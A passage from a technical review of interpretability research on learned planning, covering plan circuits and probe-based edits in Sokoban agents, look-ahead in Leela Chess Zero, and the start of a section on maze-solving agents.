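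"Local search over routes" is probably a fair description. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned searcher that Hubinger and colleagues described. If it is one, its objective is something like "find routes that connect", which is related to the training reward but not identical to it.

### The record in the checkpoints

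Taufeeque and colleagues examined checkpoints saved during the 2 billion steps of training to find out when the winner-takes-all mechanism forms. At each checkpoint, they computed two averages over the kernels between short-term box-movement channels. $S$ is the average weight from a direction to itself, such as "down" to "down", and $C$ is the average weight from one direction to another, such as "down" to "right". A winner-takes-all mechanism requires a positive $S$ and a negative $C$.

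They combined the two in a measure that they call the normalized self-cross difference:

$$\text{WTA}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S - C}{|S| + |C|}$$

It ranges from −1 to +1, and they describe +1 as the ideal structure.

| Environment steps | Average weights | Normalized difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 million | Both near zero | About −1 |
| 10 to 19 million | $S$ becomes positive and $C$ becomes negative | Rises sharply to +1 |
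| 19 million to 2 billion | $S$ grows to about 0.5 and $C$ to about −0.2 | Stays at +1 |

The measure reaches +1 after just under 1% of training. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the change between 10 and 19 million steps as a rapid phase transition and conclude that the full structure has emerged by 19 million steps.

The formula alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the ratio doesn't depend on the size of the average weights $S$ and $C$ when they have opposite signs. If $S$ is positive and $C$ is negative, $S - C$ equals $|S| + |C|$, so the ratio is exactly +1. Averages of 0.001 and −0.001 therefore give the same ratio as 0.5 and −0.2. With the signs reversed, the ratio is exactly −1.

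A ratio like this will jump even if the weights change at a steady pace. Suppose that $S$ rises by 0.001 per million steps, $C$ falls by 0.001 per million steps, and both pass through zero at 15 million steps. The ratio is −1 just before that point and +1 just after it. If $S$ instead crosses zero at 12 million steps and $C$ at 18 million, the ratio climbs in a straight line from −1 to +1 between those two points. The width of the transition then depends only on the gap between the two crossings, not on how fast the weights change.

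The value of −1 in the first 10 million steps may mean equally little, although Taufeeque and colleagues say that, if anything, it shows the opposite pattern, in which different directions encourage one another. An untrained network's weights are random and centred on zero, so both averages start close to zero with signs that depend on chance. If the signs are independent, about a quarter of untrained networks would score −1.

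The averages are more informative than the ratio. Both are near zero for 10 million steps, and then they move apart in the directions that competition requires. How abrupt this change is depends on the unit of time. The network's weights change once every 5,120 environment steps, so the nine-million-step transition spans about 1,760 of the 391,200 updates in training.

The training settings also limit how quickly the weights can grow. With Taufeeque and colleagues' learning rate, one update can move a weight by at most about 0.0004, so an average weight needs at least 1,250 updates, or 6.4 million environment steps, to get from zero to 0.5. The transition was long enough for the connections to reach their final strength, but both averages kept growing afterwards. The learning rate falls linearly throughout training and barely changes in the first 19 million steps, so its decline can't explain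 the timing.

### Signs first, strength later

The size of these weights matters because a route's activation fades as the route gets longer. As a crude model, suppose each extra square keeps a fixed share of the previous square's activation, and a route stops being useful once its activation falls below a tenth of the starting value. The route then reaches 3 squares if each square keeps half, and 10 if each keeps 80%. A network whose weights have the right signs but are still small could plan only a push or two.

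Even after training, the network's routes fade out after 10 to 15 squares on a 40 by 40 board. Scaling up the weights that maintain its memory makes the routes extend further.

This may partly explain why the benefit of extra thinking time keeps rising steeply until about 70 million steps, well after the signs are in place. Another part of the circuit may also have been missing until then. The obstacle signals, the long-term channels and the step from box routes to the agent's own moves all have to work before a better plan can help the agent solve a level it would otherwise fail, and Taufeeque and colleagues didn't determine when any of them formed.

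Limited planning could begin before 19 million steps, and before the network develops competition between routes. A network that could extend routes but not choose between them would still find the way on levels with only one good route. It would have trouble where two routes require different next pushes, or where a route has to turn.

### Which connections come first

Taufeeque and colleagues write that the plan extension kernels and the winner-takes-all kernels emerge in distinct phases, but they don't say which emerge first. The phases they list all concern $S$, $C$ and the ratio between them. They give no separate dates for forward and backward extension, or for straight and turning extension.

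The two averages can't supply those dates, because each one mixes several mechanisms. In the simplified equation, the kernel from "right" to "right" contains the persistence weight $p$ and both straight extension weights, $a$ and $b$, so a rise in $S$ could come from any of them. The kernels between different directions contain the positive turning weights and the negative competition weights. If these cancel out, $C$ can stay near zero while both are growing.

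Researchers could separate competition, turning, forward extension and backward extension by following single positions in the kernels instead of averages. In the equation, the centre weight between two directions measures competition, and the weights next to it measure turning. Within one direction, the weight behind the square measures forward extension and the weight ahead of it measures backward extension. Many of the DRC's channels store their map a square or two out of line with the board, so researchers would have to correct for these shifts, which they have already measured in the finished network.

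The researchers identified the path channels by what they do at the end of training, and an early checkpoint may use the same channels for something else. A weight between two of these channels is therefore little evidence of planning until both channels carry future moves. Relabelling the channels at every checkpoint would show whether they take on their directions before the connections between them form, or whether the directions and connections develop together.

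### One training run, five finished networks

The timeline comes from a single training run. Taufeeque and colleagues used all the available checkpoints but don't give their spacing, so the dates of 10 and 19 million steps could each be off by as much as the gap between neighbouring checkpoints. If only a few checkpoints fall in that window, a change that looks sharp on a plot covering 2 billion steps might have been gradual, or might have taken far fewer than nine million steps.

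The evidence for the finished circuit is stronger. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights. To find the path channels, they used an automatic method that looks for channels that very reliably predict future moves in one direction. In the original network, where they had already labeled the channels by hand, the method identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 74%.

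The five networks have between 28 and 38 such channels each, including both short-term and long-term ones. The plan extension kernels look alike across runs, with high weights in the direction of extension and weights near zero elsewhere. Most of the networks also have the winner-takes-all pattern, but in some cases the connections between different directions are only weaker than those within a direction, not negative. If $C$ is positive but smaller than $S$, the normalized difference never reaches +1, even in a fully trained network that plays well, so some runs might not have a date based on that threshold.

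All five networks were trained with the same architecture and settings, so their agreement shows that the circuit isn't an accident of one set of starting weights. It doesn't show whether another kind of network would learn the circuit. FAR AI, the research organisation behind both papers, has released checkpoints from all five runs in its *learned-planner* collection. Anyone could use them to check whether the connections form in the same order each time, and whether extra thinking time starts to help later in runs where the connections form later.

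## Whether the plans that probes find in Sokoban agents drive their actions

The circuit in the DRC's weights shows how a stored plan could reach the agent's next move, but a plan that a probe can read may still play no part in choosing that move. The activations that the probe reads could predict the agent's moves even if changing those activations wouldn't change what the agent does.

### How a good probe score can mislead

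A probe given enough of the board could work out the answer itself, for example by learning that an agent usually pushes a box onto a neighbouring target, even if the network stores nothing about the future. Bush and colleagues' probes trained on the raw board scored low, which makes this unlikely.

That comparison doesn't rule out that the probe results are a by-product of the architecture. Convolutional layers mix information from neighbouring squares even when their weights are random, so the memory at one square can contain more about its surroundings than the raw board does at that square. An untrained network of the same design is a stricter baseline, and the low probe scores at the earliest checkpoints partly serve as one.

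Control tasks test whether a probe is flexible enough to learn arbitrary labels. Researchers train it as usual, but on labels such as a random direction for each arrangement of a square and its neighbours. If it learns these too, its success on the real labels is little evidence that the agent represents a plan. A probe with 160 parameters should have trouble memorising thousands of random labels.

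None of these controls rules out correlated features. Suppose the network estimates the remaining reward using a channel that marks the squares between a box and its nearest target. Boxes often travel over those squares, so a probe could use the channel to predict pushes. The network would have learned this information, but changing the channel might not affect the agent's moves.

### Sending the agent the long way round

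Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In 200 "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent has to walk to the area with the boxes and targets. In 200 "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes are already next to targets and the fourth can take either route. Each set consists of 25 designs, each in eight reflected or rotated versions.

At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's memory at each square of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at one square at the start of the long route, until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

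| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, probe vectors | Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | Box-Shortcut, probe vectors | Box-Shortcut, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same length as the probe's, and they worked surprisingly often. Each figure is an average over five sets of vectors, and for Agent-Shortcut levels the random sets had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. With averages this low, so wide a spread means that at each layer at least one random set redirected the agent in more than half the levels. Disturbing every square of the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it, whatever the disturbance represents in the network. The result for Box-Shortcut levels at layer 3 is therefore the most convincing, because random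 vectors almost never worked there.

The edits also changed parts of the plan that the researchers hadn't touched. In their examples, after four steps, the decoded plan followed the long route well beyond the edited square. These changes suggest that the network built a new plan around the edit. A changed reading at the edited square wouldn't be evidence of this, since the probe would simply detect its own vector there.

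When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and edited only the long route, their success rate dropped, much more for the agent's path than for box routes. They suggest that the network plans the agent's path largely by avoiding squares marked "never". The high success rates in Agent-Shortcut levels therefore depend heavily on marking the short route "never".

### Replacing thinking time with an edit

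Those edits made the agent play worse. Bush and colleagues also tried to improve its play in the 200 Cutoff levels, where it normally blocks the corridor unless it has thinking steps.

One edit marked the entrance as a square the agent would step onto when entering the corridor. Another marked the near box as one the agent would push aside. The researchers repeated the edit at every tick until the near box moved. At suitable layers and strengths, both kinds of edit led the agent to solve levels that it otherwise solved only with extra thinking time.

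The entrance edit is the more informative of the two because it supplies only a later part of the agent's walk, not what to do with the box. The network itself has to determine that the box must not block that path. This supports the idea that thinking steps help by letting a planned path extend back to the entrance.

It also makes the rival explanation from the corridor experiment less likely, namely that a simple warning about an unfinished box in the corridor spreads to the entrance. The probe's vector might still contain such a warning, since the agent usually walks towards unfinished boxes. Researchers could check by writing the opposite direction at the entrance, as if the agent were going to walk out of the corridor. If the vector acts only as a warning, this should work equally well.

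At layer 2, the entrance edit was highly successful, but the box edit did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the entrance edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects the conflict at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, then revises the box's route at layer 3.

### Edits on hard levels

A hand-built level with two clear routes makes it easy to redirect an agent. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on their own DRC, using positions from the hard Boxoban levels and trying to change whatever the agent was about to do. For a probe with weights $p$ and activations $h$, their edit is

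$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p^\top h).$$

Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that brings the probe's score $p^\top h$ to at least $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 30, their edit raises a score of 4 by 26 and leaves a score of 35 unchanged, while Bush and colleagues' edit adds the same vector in both cases. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero, and they report that they needed this more precise method to see any effect on hard levels.

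| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average success of edits | Success with any of the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A good probe score doesn't guarantee that edits made with the probe will strongly affect the agent's actions. The probe for the next box scores slightly higher than the probe for the agent's direction, and edits made with either rarely change what the agent does.

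The last column reports a measure that Taufeeque and colleagues introduced because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would obviously trap a box. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping the box. But three attempts will succeed more often than one anyway. If each attempt independently succeeded 49.3% of the time, at least one would succeed 87% of the time, and at 7.1% the figure would be 20%. The observed results are 82.5% and 20.7%, so the higher figures don't by themselves show that the agent was avoiding bad pushes. Comparing the success rates of harmful and harmless pushes would test that directly.

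The two studies seem to disagree about which part of the plan matters. Bush and colleagues steered the agent's path more reliably than box routes, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues found that editing the agent's path had little effect. Much of the difference probably comes from how they edited the plans. Bush and colleagues closed off the whole short route at every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square that the agent, box or target currently occupied, so the rest of the old plan remained in memory and could override the change.

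Other results from Taufeeque and colleagues fit this explanation. In an almost empty level, they edited the box's route for four steps, and the agent followed the edited route. When they stopped, the agent switched to a shorter one. The network also replaced a poor plan with a better one in most cases where they stopped forcing the poor plan. An edit can therefore fail because the network repaired its plan, rather than because it wasn't using the plan.

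### Editing channels directly

An edit can also fail because the probe relies on the wrong activations. Suppose the agent's push depends only on channel A, but channel B is usually active on the same squares. A probe that computes A + 2B may predict pushes very well. To raise the probe's score by 10, the edit adds 2 to A and 4 to B, so most of the change is to a channel that doesn't affect the push. An edit of the same size to A alone would raise A by about 4.5.

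In *Interpreting learned search*, another version of their work on the circuit, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by editing the channels they had labelled by hand. They used 10,000 positions and counted a success if they could make the agent take any alternative action, so the results are roughly comparable with the last column above.

| Edited channels | Success |
|---|---|
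| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
| Both | 88.1% |
| Next move, marked at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |

The researchers conclude that probes find a representation that predicts the agent's behaviour but doesn't cause it. The evidence is strong for the agent's own path, because success rose from 20.7% to 53.2%. For box routes, success rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%, and the error margins overlap. The box probe seems to have found mostly the right activations.

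The figure for agent-movement channels is probably still too low, because these channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test also included moments when it was. The near-perfect results for the next-move channels are less impressive than they look, because the network's output layers read the agent's move from these channels, so editing them is almost the same as editing the output.

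### Wiping the plan from memory

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether the agent needs the plan it carries over from earlier moves. At each step, they replaced the memory in some channels with what the network would have stored had it started from a blank memory and seen only the previous board. The network could still compute something new in those channels, but it lost what it had built up there over earlier moves.

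For this test, they regrouped the 96 channels into 59 "path" channels, which include those that mix several directions, and 37 others, which include the next-move channels.

| Wiped channels | Drop in solve rate on medium levels |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Wiping path channels did about four times as much damage as wiping an equal number of other channels, so the agent depends heavily on what the path channels store. The other channels may still matter. Several of them mark targets, which the network can recompute from the board, so wiping their memory would do little harm even if the agent relied on them heavily.

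Another ablation distinguishes more clearly between what the network stores and what it uses. A ConvLSTM keeps two sets of numbers, a cell state and an output called the hidden state, which look very similar in this network. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of each step, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent solved no levels. The network gets most of what it needs from its previous step through the hidden state, so a probe could read a good plan from a cell state that the agent could often do without. This may not be true of Bush and colleagues' agent, which they steered successfully by editing its cell state.

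### Changing how the plan develops

The experiments described so far changed or removed a plan, but Taufeeque and colleagues also interfered with the process that revises it. Negative activation normally weakens a route at a wall. When they made this activation positive on a 20 by 20 level, the network stopped backtracking and produced a route straight through the wall.

They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a route was about to lose more than half its activation next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative activation in the short-term channels, including competition between directions. The test measured the plan, not the agent's moves, so it shows what causes the network to drop a route but not how often dropping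 one keeps the agent from failing a level.

Scaling up the weights that maintain the network's memory makes its routes extend further and lets it solve larger levels. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 let it solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, compared with 15 by 15 before. Because almost any careless edit can make a network play worse, an improvement that the proposed mechanism predicts is much harder to explain as general disruption than a decline would be. However, with a factor of 1.4 on a 40 by 40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

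### When a readable plan starts to matter

All these results come from fully trained networks, but they affect how to interpret probe scores from earlier checkpoints. Even in these networks, the place where a plan is easiest to read can differ from the place where changing it has the most effect.

Edits to a plan can work best at an earlier layer than the one where probes decode it most accurately. In a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move, Bush and colleagues found that probes decoded box routes slightly better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but Box-Shortcut edits worked much better at layer 6. In a ResNet with 24 blocks, edits were very successful at the first block, although probes for box routes kept improving until about the tenth. Later layers may hold a more accurate copy of the plan after the network has already used an earlier version to choose its action.

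During training, probes could similarly detect a plan before it guides the agent's moves. The network has to estimate its future reward as well as choose moves, and that reward depends partly on how many steps are left. Training on the reward estimate could lead the network to store routes before its choice of moves depends on them. Conversely, a network early in training could use a rough plan in a form that a linear probe decodes poorly.

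The checkpoint studies by these two groups show when readable plans and parts of the circuit appear during training, but not when the plans begin to affect the agent's moves. To find that out, the groups would have needed to edit plans at intermediate checkpoints, which neither did.

The entrance edit in Cutoff levels would be a good basis for finding that date, because it changes a later part of the plan and tests an earlier action. At each checkpoint $k$, researchers would train new probes, mark the corridor entrance as part of the agent's future path, and record whether the first push moves the near box out of the way. The effect of the plan would be

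$$E_k = P_k(\text{box moved aside} \mid \text{plan edit}) - P_k(\text{box moved aside} \mid \text{random edit}),$$

where each $P_k$ is a share of repeated attempts. Counting the first push matters because an early agent might respond correctly to the edit and still fail the level through a later mistake. The random edits would account for pushes that go the right way by luck. There should be many more than five sets of them, given how much their effects varied in the shortcut levels.

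The strength of the edit would also have to suit each checkpoint. Activations may grow during training, so a fixed $\alpha$ of 30 could be far too strong for an early network. Researchers could instead set $\alpha$ to the probe's typical score on squares that the agent goes on to visit.

If the edits fail at an early checkpoint, that may be because the probe is inaccurate. To check, researchers could train probes on the finished agent with corrupted labels, so that these probes score as badly as the early ones. If they still steer the finished agent but the early probes don't steer the early agent, the early agent probably isn't using its plan in the same way. Repeating the comparison over several training runs would show whether $E_k$ rises together with the probe scores or millions of steps later.

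## Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Researchers have also intervened on future moves in chess, but only in networks that had finished training, so their studies of Leela Chess Zero don't show when look-ahead appeared. Jenner and colleagues began this work by testing whether Leela's network, without its search, uses information about later moves.

Each player's turn counts as one move. The first move is the one the network has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the network's next move.

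### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

To find positions where heuristics were likely to fail, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. They filtered out the easy ones using Little Demon 2, a much weaker network with 390,000 weights. If it gave more than 10% probability to any of the winning side's moves in the best line, they discarded the puzzle.

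They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles passed. (Cruz, who reused this set, reports stricter limits for the weak network: under 5% for the first move and over 70% for the reply.)

A puzzle that Little Demon 2 fails to solve doesn't necessarily require look-ahead, because a larger network may solve it by having learned more patterns. The filter also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering.

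Jenner and colleagues also used the weak network to prepare the altered positions for activation patching. They tried single changes, such as adding a pawn, and kept only those that cut Leela's probability for its original move to below 10% but barely changed the weak network's probability for that move. Such a change should matter for a reason that shallow pattern-matching misses.

### A knight sacrifice, move by move

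In one of the puzzles, Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7, and White has a rook on d4.

1. White moves a knight to g6, which gives check.
2. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the file in front of the king.
3. White slides the rook from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate along that file.

The first move sacrifices a knight, and only the third move justifies the sacrifice. A network that looks ahead therefore has to connect g6, where the knight lands, with h4, where the rook will land.

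The altered version of this position differs only at h6, between h4 and the king, where a piece would block the rook's check. As expected, in an early layer, transplanting activations from the altered run reduced Leela's preference for the knight move most when done at h6. In a middle layer the effect was largest at h4, and in a late layer at g6. Information about whether the file is blocked seems to pass from h6 through h4, where the rook would later move, to g6, where the knight moves now.

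### Three kinds of evidence

The same pattern holds across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured damage as the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. At layer 10, transplanting the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

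The second kind of evidence concerns attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between squares. Each of Leela's 360 heads computes 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the puzzle above). Setting the weight for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

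Other heads link squares according to how a piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they blocked information leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that moves there. They kept the link to that piece's starting square so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

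Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It scores each square $y$ by

$$h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1} + c,$$

where $h_y$ holds the activations at that square, $t_1$ is the first move's landing square, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The highest-scoring square was correct 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% applies to puzzles that Leela solves and whose lines are nearly forced, so accuracy on ordinary positions would probably be lower.

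The interventions are less convincing in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. Most effects are weaker there, and zeroing L12H12's other weights does more damage than zeroing the weight from the third move to the first, so the head may do something else in those positions.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found look-ahead in BT4, a wider Leela network, using a different method. The method breaks the network's activations down into thousands of recurring features and traces how these affect one another. In a puzzle with the same three moves, features for a rook attack were active at h4 and influenced the features at g6 that support the knight move.

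### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's own fourth, counting the one the network is choosing. Patching its landing square had a small effect, and a probe for the move did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained network. Seven moves is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The evidence for the fifth move is stronger, but it varies greatly between types of position.

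Much of this variation depends on where the pieces land. A future move's square matters most when the two moves just before it landed on the same square, as they do when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. It matters less when all three landing squares differ, and least when the player recaptures on the square the opponent last moved to. Cruz found this order for both third and fifth moves, with some exceptions, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. L12H12 carries more of the information when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, carries more when it doesn't.

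To test whether the network looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves at least 30% probability each. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This would be expected if each continuation supports its own first move. However, the published curves are based on small groups of 36 to 111 puzzles.

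Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4. For the two moves the network rated highest, the sets of most influential features overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when it rated one move much higher than the other. Leela thus seems to build up support for competing moves largely in parallel, and its output compares the totals. This counts as search if that support reflects an evaluation of where each line leads. Cruz could not determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated pattern-matching.

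Leela can also miss short mates. Cruz built simple positions with two ways to checkmate in two moves, and the network sometimes chose neither. In one of these positions, the attention head L12H12 still weakly linked the squares of the mating moves.

### Puzzles solved in the middle layers and then lost

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles in which the network seems to find the winning move in one layer and then switch to another move in a later one. They obtained a move from each layer (numbered 0 to 14) by removing the contributions of all later layers and feeding the result to the network's output head. As chess engines, these truncated networks reached about 990 Elo after layer 5, 1,120 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13, compared with 2,270 for the full network.

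One of their examples is a knight sacrifice like the one above, but with Black to play. The knight gives check on g3, the h-pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate from h6.

| Read out after | Most likely move | Its probability | Probability of the knight sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | Queen to f2 | 24% | 7% |
| Layer 3 | Queen captures on d2 | 26% | 8% |
| Layer 6 | Knight to g3 | 27% | 27% |
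| Layer 9 | Queen to g1, with check | 49% | 19% |
| Layer 12 | Rook to h6 | 52% | 28% |
| Layer 13 | Knight to g3 | 49% | 49% |
| Full network | Knight to g3 | 88% | 88% |

The full network finds the winning move in this puzzle, but Sandmann and colleagues also found "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer ranks the winning move first and the full network plays a different move. They collected 8,648 of these using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network plays a quiet move instead in 68%.

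Leela still looks ahead in these puzzles, even though it fails to solve them. The third move's landing square is again unusually important in the middle layers, and a probe identifies it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowers the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases, as it does in solved puzzles.

It is harder to show that look-ahead is why an intermediate layer prefers the right move. About three quarters of the winning moves are checks and a similar share are captures, the kinds of move that cruder heuristics in the earlier layers favour. Some layers may therefore be right by luck. Sandmann and colleagues point out that 63% of forgotten puzzles remain solved until the last feed-forward step, the final computation before the output head. They also examined forgotten puzzles in which patching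 had detected look-ahead and the correct move led after layer 13. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 removed that lead in 30% of them. In the rest, other heads may carry the information, but the evidence is less direct.

To find what overrides the winning move, the researchers scored each layer's preferred moves on concepts from the Stockfish engine. Earlier layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers give more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers call these learned tendencies towards caution "safety priors". When they changed the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

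That result is good evidence that caution suppresses winning moves, but weaker evidence that it suppresses moves found by look-ahead. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push made the network solve 519 puzzles it had failed and fail 129 it had solved. With the push, it solved 62% of the forgotten puzzles in that set and 34% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that roughly 45% of the gains were puzzles that no layer had solved. Bold moves are often the answer to puzzles, so a bolder network will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

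Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether Leela's network favored quiet moves because the search it learns from did too. When they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it placed an average of 93% of its visits on the winning move. The network had failed to match its training target, probably because its training games rarely contained positions like these.

### How look-ahead and heuristics combine

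Leela seems to combine look-ahead and heuristics rather than switch between them. Each layer adds to a running total of activations at every square, and the output head scores a move from the totals at its starting and landing squares. Look-ahead and cautious heuristics can therefore push the same move's score in opposite directions. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that these effects simply add, although in the real network they don't.

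| Position | Effect of look-ahead | Effect of caution | Log odds of the sacrifice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved puzzle | +3 | −1 | +2 | 88% |
| Forgotten puzzle | +3 | −4 | −1 | 27% |
| Forgotten puzzle, look-ahead removed | 0 | −4 | −4 | 2% |

Look-ahead contributes as much in puzzles the network has forgotten how to solve as in those it solves, but it plays a different move in the forgotten ones. In one forgotten mate-in-two puzzle, zeroing the weight in attention head L12H12 lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

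Training can easily leave a network in this state. Most moves that give away a piece are bad, and the network uses the same weights for every position. A general penalty on such moves therefore improves its predictions on average, even if the penalty is too strong in the few positions where a sacrifice wins.

Lin and colleagues describe a case in BT4 that may be similar. White can checkmate in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of only 29% and slightly prefers a pawn capture. Weakening the network's representation of a White pawn that plays no part in the mate raises the mating move to 91%. They conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defence. However, most of the change comes from a sharp fall in the scores of the two rival moves, not from a higher score for the mate, so the pawn may matter mainly because it makes those moves look playable.

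### Why layer order is not training order

The readouts from successive layers progress from aimless queen moves to greedy captures, checks and finally a sound sacrifice. This resembles the way a chess player improves, but it happens within a few milliseconds of computation, when the network's weights no longer change, so it is not a record of how the network learned.

An early checkpoint has all 15 layers, each poorly trained, whereas the finished network truncated after layer 5 has six fully trained layers that learned to prepare information for the other nine. The truncated network may also play badly because the output head can't use its activations, which later layers would normally convert into a usable form. Its 990 Elo therefore doesn't correspond to any stage of training.

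The depth at which a network does a computation can change without any training. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer design used in both Leela and Maia-3, an eight-layer model that imitates human players of a chosen rating. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* reports that when Maia-3's rating setting rises from 700 to 2500, with the weights unchanged, the average depth of the heads that affect a knight fork, weighted by the size of their effect, increases by 0.88 layers.

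Layer order loosely constrains what the network could have learned first. L12H12 has nothing useful to carry until earlier layers store something about the third move on that move's landing square. But those layers could have started marking squares where a rook would be dangerous long before the head used that information, or the two could have developed together.

The last layers' bias against giving pieces away could also develop before look-ahead during training, although it acts after look-ahead in the network's computation. AlphaZero learned the value of material fairly early in training, and this bias requires little more than that.

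### What Leela's archive could show

No published study appears to have tested Leela's look-ahead at successive checkpoints, or compared it across sizes or generations of the network. Sandmann and colleagues came closest by repeating their layer-by-layer readout on four more networks from the project's public archive, but they didn't repeat the look-ahead tests. Together with the original, these networks cover three widths, two depths (10 and 15 layers) and several training generations. In all of them, the correct move for some puzzles appeared at an earlier layer but was lost by the final one. There is also evidence of look-ahead in a second network, BT4, but both it and the original are strong, fully trained and 15 layers deep.

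Researchers could use the archive for a first comparison by running the same puzzles and altered positions through networks of different ages. For each network, they could record the effect of patching the third move's landing square, the accuracy of a newly trained probe, and the share of puzzles solved. They would have to search each network for heads that function like L12H12, since these may be in a different place. Older Leela networks are convolutional and have no attention heads, but patching and probes would still work on them.

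Comparing generations would mix the effects of training and design. Monroe and colleagues report that their transformer design alone added more than 100 Elo to Leela. Comparing checkpoints from a single run would avoid this problem.

An early checkpoint would fail most of these puzzles, but the tests may still work on it. The forgotten puzzles show that look-ahead can be measurable even when the network rates another move higher. Look-ahead could therefore appear in the activations well before it improves the network's play, in which case a study that tracked only solved puzzles would date its emergence too late.

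The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from search results that an earlier Leela network had produced, so it had strong examples to imitate from its first update. Even if we knew exactly when it acquired look-ahead, a network that starts from random play and learns from its own games might do so at a quite different stage.

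## What maze-solving networks learn, and when

Most of the mazes in this research require less planning than they seem to, because they contain no loops. Exactly one route connects any two squares, so a solver only has to work out which branch to take at each fork and never has to compare two routes to the goal.

Researchers have studied three kinds of network on such mazes: agents trained by reward, transformers trained on written solutions, and recurrent networks trained on pictures of solutions. The most direct evidence about timing comes from the transformers.

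### Agents trained to find cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 convolutional networks for 200 million steps each, on 100,000 mazes. An agent earned 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. For network $n$, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right $n$ by $n$ squares during training. When the cheese was elsewhere in later tests, the agents sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

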